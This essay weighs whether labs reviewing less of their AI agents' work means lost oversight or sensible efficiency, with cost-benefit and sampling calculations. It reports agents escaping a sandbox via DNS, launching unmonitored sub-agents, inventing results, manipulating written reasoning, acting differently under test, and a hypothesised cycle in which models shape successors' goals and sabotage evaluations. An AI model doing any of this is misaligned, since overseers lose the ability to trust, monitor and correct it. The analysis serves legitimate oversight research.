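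Shen and Tamkin's results partly support this, but testing seems to teach people something only if they do it themselves. The seven participants who asked the assistant only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, while the four who repeatedly had it debug or check their code averaged 24%, the lowest score of any group. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to solve them.

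The reply therefore works well for a researcher like Pachocki, who keeps the design, but not for a project in which agents plan the experiments, run them and fix whatever breaks. Anthropic now rates about a quarter of its AI research as work that Claude leads from a high-level request. Even a researcher who keeps the design can miss faults in the code. The person who planned the duplicate-page experiment could understand the plan perfectly and never learn that the filter threw away every short page.

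The ability to intervene is a separate matter, because stopping a run takes much less understanding than correcting it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an agent used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. People could still intervene, even though they review almost none of what OpenAI's agents do. Most of the delay came after the flag reached a person, so a higher review ratio would not have shortened it.

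A larger incident could be harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose people review 50 a week, a backlog that would take 100 weeks to clear. They acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency, and any sensible one would. But the example shows that the capacity to respond depends on how many trained reviewers a lab has ready, which its ordinary ratio doesn't measure.

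There is good evidence that people are losing their understanding of the work, at least where agents do the design as well as the coding, but much weaker evidence that they are losing the ability to intervene.

### Does anything replace human review?

Automated checks cover far more of the agents' work than people ever could, so the question is how much those checks catch.

Pistillo and colleagues list several weaknesses of the monitors. A monitor may share blind spots with the agents it checks, especially if both are versions of the same model. OpenAI reports monitoring its models in "most" settings rather than all. Agents at OpenAI have also launched other agents with the monitoring switched off.

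Another weakness is that monitors rely partly on the reasoning that many models write out as they work, called a chain of thought. Reading it has been one of the main ways to check what an agent is trying to do, but Fortune (2026) reports Pachocki's warning that the ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they write down, and some can now complete complex tasks without writing any. A monitor can still read the agent's actions, but it has less evidence about why the agent took them.

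Kirgis and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on a separate question, whether AI can also judge the quality of research. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors then graded what the agent wrote as if it were a conference submission. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and the agent couldn't look up their answers because they weren't public.

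One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table's data no longer resembles the data a model is designed to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing credit for experiments. They did all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

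In the second paper, the agent made a mistake that an expert could catch. It tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that they failed, and then argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The code ran, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented any experiments, but the conclusion still didn't follow from the results. Software tests wouldn't catch this because the mistake is in the reasoning.

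The agents could send their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which did catch the problem. It objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't show that nothing works, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But it mostly gave the papers a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts', and it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a new approach. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

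The experts added a judgement about which faults were fatal and a rejection that the agents couldn't avoid by adding caveats. This advantage is too small to support the argument if the claim is that only people can see the faults. It is still large in practice, because a lab that followed the agents' own process would have ended up with two polished papers that didn't answer their questions.

Expert review of the finished papers also had limits. Kirgis and colleagues found some problems only when they went through the logs. One agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Helper agents had misreported or invented results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. Automated review can evidently do well when it has a record to check claims against.

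Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions themselves, which could have made them harsher. Both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and labs have released better models since. They also don't know how much of a frontier lab's research is this open-ended. When the goal is to raise a well-defined score, an automated check may be enough.

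Automated checking already seems better than reading when a computer can verify a proof. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI produced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Around 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person something like 4,000 years to read full-time. A computer had verified the result, so people don't need to read everything the agents wrote, though they still need to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. Very little AI research comes with a proof, so this exception covers only a small part of what labs do.

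The most serious problem for this premise is that nobody has shown human review to be adequate either. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting faults in real agent transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published equivalent test of the people who review what these systems pass on. Anthropic states that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of that step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Chan and colleagues also note that it is unclear how often AI-introduced errors escape human review.

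There is good reason to keep some people involved in review, even if AI reviewers are held to no higher standard than people have met, because people and AI probably miss different things. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 serious faults. A second copy with the same blind spots would miss the same 20. A person who catches only half of the faults in what she reads, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would find 10 of those 20. A fairly poor human reviewer can therefore add more than another copy of a good automated one. This advantage shrinks if she works from a summary written by the same model, as many reviewers of flagged transcripts do.

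The lost-oversight argument is correct that no lab has published a demonstration that its automated checks are good enough to stand alone. That doesn't mean the checks are worse than the human review they replaced. Without evidence that they are worse, the argument shows only that labs are taking a risk by reviewing less, not that they have lost oversight.

### Do faults accumulate in later models?

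Faults in AI research can spread further than faults in most software because the product is often another model, which may then help build the next one. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI systems already generate and filter training data and supply the reward signal, which scores a model's answers during training. If a model trained on badly filtered text then writes or selects data for its successor, some of the damage could carry over even after someone has fixed the filter.

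A lab's beliefs can also pass on faults. If a lab had accepted the claim that no detector could work, it might have dropped a promising line of research. That mistake would be harder to find than a broken filter, which leaves broken code, because nothing in the lab's later models would show what was missing.

Whether faults pile up depends on how many survive from one model to the next. If each generation of research adds *f* new lasting faults and a share *s* of the old ones carries over, then:

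faults in the next model = *s* × faults in this model + *f*

If each generation adds 10 new faults and half of the old ones carry over, successive models have 10, 15 and 17.5 faults, and the number levels off at 20. If 90% carry over, it levels off at 100. Less effective review can let in more new faults and leave more old ones in place. The total grows without limit only if *s* is at least 1, meaning that each old fault leads on average to at least one in the next model.

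Pistillo and colleagues fear something like that last case. In what they call a "misalignment cycle", an agent with goals its developers didn't intend influences its successor's training so that the successor has similar goals. The agent might also sabotage the evaluations that would reveal the problem. Each model would be more capable than the last and better able to repeat the process. Agents have already tried to break into outside companies and government websites, which shows that they sometimes act against their developers' wishes. But Pistillo and colleagues don't describe a case of the full cycle, and they label their diagram of it as illustrative.

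The natural objection is that labs test every new model heavily and have always dealt with inherited mistakes. Human researchers also write faulty filters and abandon good ideas. If a fault makes a model noticeably worse at coding or mathematics, somebody will see the lower score and look for the cause. Most ordinary faults probably do get diluted or discovered this way.

Testing works only for faults that the tests measure. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". Models are also getting better at recognising a test and behaving differently during it. A fault in a model's goals could therefore survive several rounds of testing that would catch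 a fault in its arithmetic.

With less review, faults can accumulate, and the most concerning are those that no evaluation detects. The possibility of runaway growth deserves attention, but so far it is based on reasoning about incentives and access rather than on an observed case.

### When everything is approved

Even if all four premises are true, a falling ratio would still be a poor measure of lost oversight, because a lab with a ratio of 100% can lose oversight if approval becomes a formality.

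OpenAI's figures suggest how this could happen. With 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday, a researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work, and no time to plan experiments or think about results. If her company required her to approve everything and also do the rest of her job, she would start approving work she hadn't read. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

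People can also read a proposal and still follow the agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly assigned to favour. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen that option anyway. But it suggests that a person's approval of an important decision is weak evidence of independent judgement, particularly when the agent also wrote the list of options.

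In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, issued a statement that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". A lab could satisfy the approval part by having someone click a button before each training run. Bodkin and colleagues want people to show that they understand the work, partly because of a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. A rule that required only more approvals would raise the review ratio but could leave each reviewer less time to understand the work.

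Oversight can also survive a falling ratio if the people who direct the work still design it, test it and know when to distrust the results. Anthropic similarly says in its summary of Shen and Tamkin's experiment that people will still need the skills to catch errors and guide what AI produces. The lost-oversight argument is therefore strongest when agents both design and carry out the research and no reliable test would reveal its faults. A choice about how to train a model's goals could easily be of this kind. If people stop reviewing that work, they lose their main remaining way to understand it, and a mistake may carry over into the next model. The argument is much weaker for a small fix to a graphing tool, because a test can show whether the fix works and a fault is unlikely to reach any model.

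## The argument that reviewing low-stakes work is waste

If an agent gets the colours on a graph wrong, somebody notices and asks for a fix, which takes a few minutes. An engineer who reviews the code first may spend longer than that. People who see the falling ratio as justified efficiency think most agent work is this easy to redo, and that reviewing it takes scarce expert attention away from work that matters. Their argument also assumes that somebody can tell in advance which work is low-stakes, though they mention this less often.

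### Teams that already work this way

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced about a million lines, including the tests, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team started with three engineers and grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

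People on this team may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex checks its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, revises until they approve, and often merges the result itself. Lopopolo defends this by saying that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible on a team with low output.

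Corrections seem to have taken a fair amount of time at first. Codex copies patterns it finds in the existing code, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. For three engineers, that is about 24 hours a week. The project averaged roughly 70 merged changes a week, so cleanup took about 20 minutes per change, enough for at least a quick review of each one, though reviews wouldn't have caught every bad pattern. The team then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents scan for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This may well have solved the problem, but Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how such a codebase holds up over years.

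Boris Cherny's 2026 post "Steps of AI Adoption" presents this way of working as a stage in a company's progress. He says Anthropic is at step 3 and moving towards step 4. Bodkin and colleagues write that people at step 3 already manage only by exception, and that the safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents.

Individual engineers also sort their work by stakes. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers delegated work that was easy to check or low-stakes, such as throwaway debugging code, and kept checking work where mistakes mattered. They said they could fully delegate 0 to 20% of their work.

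*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website about Lopopolo's post, makes a more modest version of the argument. A harness is the set of instructions, tests and tools around an agent. The commentary recommends building one that directs human input to where it matters most, without necessarily trying to eliminate it. People who worry about lost oversight doubt that labs can achieve this aim, but few would object to it.

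### How scarce is attention?

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. They also report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, gives the 80% figure as a share of the elapsed time in sessions. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents may be waiting for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals, so the figure doesn't measure review time alone. An agent that has finished its task and has no new one is also waiting, and so, presumably, is one whose user is away.

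Agents can also spend most of their time waiting even when the person directing them is always busy. Suppose an engineer runs five agents and gives each one 12 minutes of attention an hour, which fills her hour. If each agent then works for 12 minutes on her instructions, it waits for the other 48 minutes, or 80% of the time. She could cut the waiting by running fewer agents, but she would get less done.

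The waiting may not matter. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, notes that people are clearly the bottleneck, but points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. A waiting agent uses very little computing power. The delay matters if the work is urgent or other work depends on it, but plenty of small errands can wait overnight.

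The amount of text is better evidence that attention is scarce. The report estimates that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Reading for 40 hours would cover less than a tenth of it. Even in marketing and communications, the reading would take 12 hours. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents in Anthropic's research organisations worked 19 hours for every hour that employees worked.

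People at Anthropic therefore can't read everything, whatever they think about the value of review. *Flow-by-Flow* is about institutions such as patent offices, which can't easily control how many applications arrive, but a lab chooses how many agents to start. When its people can't keep up, it could run fewer agents, so reading less is a choice to give up some review rather than some of the agents' work.

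It is also unclear what staff do with the time they save by reviewing less. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions spent on "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising agents) rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the meta-work is probably useful oversight, since it includes building tools that show what the agents are doing. But engineers submitted about five times as much code per person as six months earlier, and one employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. If a lab stops reading minor fixes and uses the time to start more agents, the risky work gets no more attention than before.

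Under the efficiency argument, labs would still review high-risk actions, but a survey by the software company JumpCloud suggests that organisations don't always keep those reviews. Krishna (2026), in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, reports that the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. This is weak evidence here because it comes from a vendor's own survey, which isn't about AI labs.

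### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule makes the efficiency argument precise. A review pays when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that a piece of work contains a fault, *d* is the probability that the reviewer detects it, *L* is the loss if the fault escapes, and *c* is the cost of the review. *L* should include only the extra damage from finding the fault late or never, because somebody has to fix it either way.

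Suppose a review costs $50, 2% of pieces of work contain a fault, and a reviewer catches 60% of those faults. Review then saves money only if a fault would cost more than 50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about $4,170. If a fault would cost only $1,000, a lab reviewing 10,000 pieces would spend $500,000 to prevent an expected $120,000 in losses.

Better agents strengthen this argument. If the fault rate fell to 0.5%, the break-even loss would rise to about $16,700. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research that people check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them, which would raise the break-even loss further. But if the fault rate falls to a quarter of what it was while output grows tenfold, the lab has two and a half times as many faults as before, so it may be right to skip each review and still need to worry about the total.

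When reviewers are short of time, the case for skipping low-stakes work is stronger than the basic rule suggests. A piece in which a fault could cause $10,000 of damage is above the threshold, and reviewing it prevents an average of $120 in losses. But if the reviewer has time for only one more piece, and a fault in the other candidate could cause $100,000 of damage, she gives up $1,200 of expected savings by choosing the smaller one. A reviewer who can't get to everything should start with the pieces where *p* × *d* × *L* is largest relative to the time they take to review, even if this leaves some worthwhile reviews undone.

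The rule leaves out what the reviewer learns about the system by reading, which is hard to quantify. It also requires a value for *L*, which labs have to estimate before anything goes wrong.

Suppose a lab labels a large group of items as $1,000 risks, but a few could cause $1 million of damage. The lab can't tell which, and every item in the group has the same fault and detection rates.

| Items that really carry $1 million | Average loss from a fault | Expected saving per $50 review | Does reviewing the group pay? |
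|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $12 | No |
| 1 in 500 | $2,998 | $36 | No |
| 1 in 315 | about $4,170 | $50 | Break-even |
| 1 in 200 | $5,995 | $72 | Yes |

So the lab can tolerate some wrong labels. If one item in 500 is mislabeled, it should still skip the reviews, even though those items are a thousand times as dangerous as their labels suggest. If one in 200 is mislabeled, it should review the whole group, including the 199 harmless items for each dangerous one.

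The lab would have trouble learning from experience which of these situations it was in. If one item in 200 is mislabelled, only one in 10,000 is both mislabelled and faulty (1/200 × 1/50). If the lab merges 10,000 items without review, there is about a 37% chance that none of them has a million-dollar fault. In that case it would have saved $500,000, suffered about 200 cheap faults and concluded that skipping review was right. A lab that has skipped these reviews for months without a disaster therefore has less evidence that the policy is sound than it may think.

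### Checking a random sample

A lab that doesn't read all its low-stakes work can read a random sample of it. Solving the earlier formula for random samples for *n* gives the number of checks a reviewer needs to find at least one fault with confidence *C*, when a fraction *p* of all items have one:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

If a quarter of items have the fault, the formula gives 16.008 for 99% confidence, so the reviewer needs 17 checks. If one item in 10,000 has the fault, she needs about 30,000 checks for 95% confidence. These numbers assume that she recognises every fault she sees. If she catches only 60% of them, 0.6 × *p* replaces *p* in the formula and she needs more checks.

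| Items with the fault | Confidence | Checks if she catches every fault | Checks if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 99% | 17 | 29 |
| 1 in 200 | 95% | 598 | 998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 | about 50,000 |

Sampling is therefore very good at showing that an agent is unreliable at a routine job. A lab could find out for less than $1,000 that a quarter of an agent's graphs are wrong. But looking for the million-dollar faults in the earlier example would take 30,000 checks at $50 each, or $1.5 million, which is more than reading all 10,000 items would cost.

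Looking for wrong labels costs much less than looking for faults, because wrong labels are much more common. If someone checks about 950 random "low-stakes" items and finds none that could cause $1 million of damage, the lab can be 95% confident that the share that could is below the break-even point of one in 315. At $50 each, the checks cost less than $50,000. A lab that wants to stop reviewing a class of work should probably do this first, and repeat it as the work changes. The checks require people who can recognise high stakes when they look carefully.

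The formula also requires the checks to be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of a fault in the next. Drawing items at random from everything the agents produced comes close to this, even if the faults are clustered in a few projects, but reading whatever is easiest to reach does not. Suppose one agent run in four goes wrong and spoils everything it produces. A reviewer who reads 17 items from 17 random runs has a 99% chance of finding a problem, but one who reads 17 items from a single run has only a 25% chance, because those items are all good or all bad.

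Reviewers' mistakes may not be independent either. The 60% detection rate in the table assumes that each miss is random. But if a reviewer doesn't know that dropping short pages is a problem, her detection rate for that fault is zero, however many filters she reads.

Last month's sample may also be a poor guide to this month's work, because the lab may have switched to a new model that behaves differently. And if an agent can tell which items people will check, it could act differently on the others. This matters if the purpose of review is to find deliberate sabotage, though it wouldn't normally be a concern with a broken graphing script.

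### Does the work get worse?

If skipping review let in a lot of bad code, some of it should show up later. A July 2026 study of 802 developers found that output doubled while the merge rate (the share of proposed changes accepted) and the revert rate (the share of accepted changes later undone) stayed flat.

A flat revert rate makes it less likely that doubling output will flood a project with code that visibly breaks, and visible breakage is most of the harm in low-stakes work. But twice the output at the same rate still means twice as many reverts for people to deal with.

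A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change. If people look less closely, they find fewer of the faults, so faults can increase without the revert rate rising. The made-up numbers below show how code of very different quality can have the same revert rate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a fault | 40 (4%) | 160 (8%) |
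| Share of faults that people find and revert | 50% | 25% |
| Reverts | 20 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Faults still in the code | 20 | 120 |

The revert rate is 2% in both columns, while the number of hidden faults has grown sixfold. A flat revert rate doesn't show that the same thing happened to the 802 developers, but it can't rule it out unless someone also measures how many faults people miss.

Teams that follow Lopopolo's approach may rarely revert anything. When agents can write a repair in minutes, adding a new change is often easier than undoing the old one, so the revert rate may miss faults that were fixed this way. People have also had less time to find problems in recent code. A flat merge rate is even harder to interpret, because reviewers who approve more changes without reading them would keep it high.

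Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's internal users doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The simplest explanation is that the agent improved and needed less help. This fits the efficiency argument, since a lower fault rate makes each check less valuable. But an intervention during a session isn't the same as a review, and a task that looks successful when the session ends can still contain an undetected fault.

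### When tests can replace reading

The case for skipping human review can also apply to important work that a machine can easily check, since a person may add little by reading it. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, is a useful example. A port rewrites an existing program in another language or for another kind of system while keeping its behaviour the same.

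A port is close to the best case for tests because the old program already defines the right answer. A developer can run both versions on millions of inputs and compare the results. A person reading the new code line by line would be slower and would probably miss differences that the comparison finds.

The same approach would work for part of the duplicate-page experiment. Suppose the lab already trusts a filter and asks an agent to make it faster. The lab can run both versions on a million pages and check that they keep the same ones. If the new version discards the pages under 200 words, the comparison will show it, even if nobody thought to write a test for short pages. But the lab has nothing to compare the first version of the filter with. That version could pass every test that checks whether it removes example duplicates and still discard every short page.

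It also matters who wrote the tests. If they existed before the agent started and the agent can't change them, a pass is independent evidence. In Lopopolo's project, Codex wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that misunderstands a request can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will then pass because they check for the wrong behaviour. In that case someone has to read at least the tests, which may be much shorter than the code.

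Even in good tests, two versions of a program can give identical answers while one of them leaks memory, runs slowly under heavy load or has a security hole that no ordinary input triggers. A faithful port also copies the old program's faults. People reviewing a port can focus on these gaps and skip most of the rest. Much AI research is different because the team doesn't yet know the right answer. An agent can compare a new training method with the old one, but the results are supposed to differ, so someone has to judge whether the difference is real and an improvement.

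### Misjudged stakes

The efficiency argument is weakest in assuming that people know the stakes before they decide whether to review. It is also uncertain whether most delegated work is low-stakes. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. The study covers Claude's users in general, so the share inside a lab could be quite different, and a consequential task can include many trivial steps. Still, the finding is evidence against assuming that people keep the important work for themselves.

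Small changes can also combine to cause serious problems. Suppose one agent changes a test script so that it skips any question that makes the program crash. This is a reasonable fix, since one crash would otherwise stop the whole run. A week later, another agent changes how the program handles memory, and very long questions now crash it. The script skips them, so the model is scored only on the shorter, easier questions and its score goes up. A reviewer could read either change carefully and correctly judge it minor, but together they might lead the lab to choose the wrong model.

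The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and 100 changes make 4,950. Most pairs are unrelated, and a well-organised codebase keeps them that way. The strict boundaries in Lopopolo's project serve this purpose, among others, by using automated checks to limit which parts of the code can depend on which others. But those boundaries wouldn't help with the test script, because it is supposed to depend on the program it tests.

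Bodkin and colleagues' proposed audits avoid some of this problem by examining a whole contribution, which they define by its purpose and effect. A single contribution could include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Someone who had to explain how the lab chose its new model might notice that the test had lost its hardest questions, even if each change looked harmless.

A fault in a shared tool can be costly even when it does little damage in any one place. If a mistake in a graphing function wastes $20 of somebody's time in one experiment, a $50 review to find it isn't worthwhile. If 500 experiments use the function, the same mistake costs $10,000, well above the $4,170 threshold. Lopopolo's team prefers shared tools to separate copies because it can enforce a rule in one place. This makes faults easier to fix once somebody finds them, but until then they affect everyone who uses the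 tool. Separate copies don't fully prevent this, since Codex reproduces whatever patterns it finds.

Passi and Singh (2026) raise a similar concern in *The Oversight Fallacy* about agents that can act across many systems at once, because a small mistake can spread through workflows. How much review an agent needs therefore depends on its access as well as its task. An agent tidying files in a temporary copy of the data can do very little harm, but the same request is high-stakes if the agent has permission to delete the original.

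Stakes can also change after the decision to skip review. A researcher may let an agent write a throwaway script, label it low-stakes, then find it useful and keep it. Six months later, another agent copies the script into the system that prepares training data. The label was right when she chose it, but nobody updated it. A lab could deal with this by requiring a new decision about review whenever code moves into a more important system, provided it can detect the move.

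Someone also has to sort the low-stakes work from the rest. *Flow-by-Flow* describes this problem at patent offices, courts and journals, where having AI sort submissions by content carries its errors into the sorting, and having people do it uses up the time it was meant to save. At a lab, the agents are not yet good at ranking their own requests for help. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compares them to someone asking for help with a juice box as urgently as someone else would with a bleeding finger. An agent that can't judge the urgency of its own requests is unlikely to decide reliably which of its changes need a reviewer.

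*Flow-by-Flow* recommends sorting by features that anyone can count, so that nobody has to judge the content first. A lab could similarly sort changes by which files they touch, how many other programs use those files, what the agent has permission to do and whether the lab can undo the result. This would catch the graphing function with 500 users and the agent that can delete the original data. It might miss the change to the test script, unless the lab had already decided that anything affecting how it scores models needs a reviewer. Choosing these rules also takes expert judgement, but the lab can do it once for thousands of changes.

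Rules like these will send many harmless changes to a person, and the cost-benefit rule suggests that a lab should accept many such reviews. In the earlier example, reviewing a $1 million item costs $50 and prevents an average of $12,000 in losses, a net gain of $11,950. Each needless review of a $1,000 item has a net cost of $38. The gain from reviewing one $1 million item therefore covers about 314 needless reviews, so a crude rule that flags far too many changes can still be worth using if the lab has enough reviewers to follow it.

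## What would tell the two readings apart

A lab could sort its work by sensible rules and still not know how many faults its reviewers catch. The review ratio measures how much of the work a person looked at, but the two readings differ on how many faults somebody notices and especially on which faults get through.

Suppose two labs each produce 10,000 pieces of work a month and have 1,000 hours to review them. In each lab, a tester secretly plants 100 faults, known as seeded faults, to measure how often reviewers catch them. Reviewers at Lab A read everything and have six minutes for each piece. Reviewers at Lab B read only the 10% that a monitor selects and have an hour for each piece.

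| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Review ratio | 100% | 10% |
| Seeded faults that reach a reviewer | 100 | 80 |
| Share of those that the reviewer notices | 20% | 70% |
| Faults caught | 20 | 56 |
| Faults that escape | 80 | 44 |

Lab B catches almost three times as many faults with a tenth of the coverage. The number caught depends on two things:

share of faults caught = share that reach a reviewer × share that the reviewer notices

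Lab B's result depends on its monitor. If people there picked their tenth of the work at random, they would see only about 10 of the 100 faults and catch 7. Lab B does better than Lab A only if the monitor sends them at least 29 of the faults.

The total number of faults caught also doesn't show how costly the missed ones are. Suppose 90 of the faults would cost $1,000 each and the other ten would cost $1 million each, and that the 80 faults Lab B's monitor selects are all cheap ones. Lab B still catches 56 faults, but the ones it misses cost about $10 million. Lab A catches only 20, but two of them are expensive, so the ones it misses cost about $8 million. Monitors can fail, so a lab has to measure these rates instead of assuming them.

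Five kinds of measurement would help show which reading is right. Each is more informative if a lab repeats it as its review ratio falls.

| Measurement | If the lab is losing oversight | If the fall is justified efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of high-stakes work | Falls along with the overall ratio | Stays close to 100% |
| Faults that escape all checks | Serious ones become more common and take longer to find | Minor ones may increase, but serious ones don't |
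| Seeded faults | The lab catches a shrinking share of the serious ones | The share holds steady or rises |
| Time to respond | Serious flags wait longer | People with fewer routine reviews respond sooner |
| Explaining the work | The people responsible increasingly can't explain important work | They can explain important work, though perhaps not every small fix |

### Coverage of high-stakes work

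To measure this, a lab lists the decisions and changes it considers high-stakes, then reports how many of each there were, how many a person reviewed and what the review involved. In the made-up lab with a 10.7% ratio, these counts would have shown whether people reviewed all the dangerous items or only half of them.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest decisions for such a list, including approving a large training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. They point out that Epoch AI's list of research tasks leaves out safety decisions like the last one, so a lab that adopted that list unchanged would miss them.

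Chan and colleagues propose surveying people each time they make a high-stakes decision. The survey would ask whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what oversight they exercised over the AI. A lab could add these questions to its process for approving a training run. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

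The labs' published review figures don't separate out high-stakes work, but there is some evidence about the biggest decisions. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge which experiments are worth running, cites a risk assessment in which METR saw no sign that four frontier labs were leaving budgets or the choice of research agenda to agents. This supports the efficiency reading, but only for those few decisions. A change to how a lab trains its models can do serious harm without being treated as an agenda or budget decision. Pistillo and colleagues also report that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents do more of the research, though Anthropic hasn't said which ones.

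A lab can raise its review coverage of high-stakes items by relabeling some of them as low-stakes. If people reviewed 300 of 600 high-stakes items, coverage is 50%. If the lab then reclassifies 200 of the unreviewed items as low-stakes, coverage rises to 75% with no additional review. Readers would need the definitions and the counts, as well as the percentage, to notice this.

A recorded approval also doesn't show that the person made her own judgement. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, run at Anthropic by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin (2026), people chose the option their agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, fifty analysts, all experienced in working out cause and effect from data, used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four decisions about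 method, such as how to measure productivity, and then recommend whether to expand the programme.

For each decision about method, the researchers randomly chose one of two reasonable options and told the agent to favour it. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about these instructions.

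Because the choice was random, analysts whom the agent didn't influence would have agreed with it about half the time. Analysts actually agreed 86% of the time, the rate expected if they followed the agent in 72% of decisions and chose independently in the rest, agreeing by chance in half of those. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched 60% of the time when it favoured the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

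This is good evidence that experts can adopt an agent's choices, but it doesn't measure how often experts miss faults. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* describes both options as defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. The experiment also had only one task. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that Anthropic configured the agents to support a particular option. The agents' influence may be weaker in everyday work.

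The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts supported expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. The researchers think this was because the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and a threshold for how effective the programme had to be. A lab might get more independent approvals if it decided in advance what result would justify adopting a change.

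### Faults that escape

An escaped defect is a fault that passes every check, whether or not someone finds it later. Chan and colleagues propose tracking defects in a random sample of merged changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each item, the lab would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped the reviewer, which defects people found, how severe they were and when they were found.

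This comes close to measuring where the two readings differ, but it takes a lot of work. The lab has to track which parts of each output AI wrote, and people can disagree about whether a questionable analysis counts as a defect. Chan and colleagues suggest easier starting points, including permission lists and software that records how researchers spend their time. Those show what agents may do and how long people spend reviewing, but not whether the reviewers find anything.

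Anthropic has published one figure about bugs that reach users. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's codebase before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

These bugs had escaped whatever checks the company used at the time. The automated reviewer caught a third of them, which suggests that it can find some bugs the existing checks miss, so adding it to those checks is likely to help. The figure doesn't show that it could replace them, because it covers only the bugs they missed.

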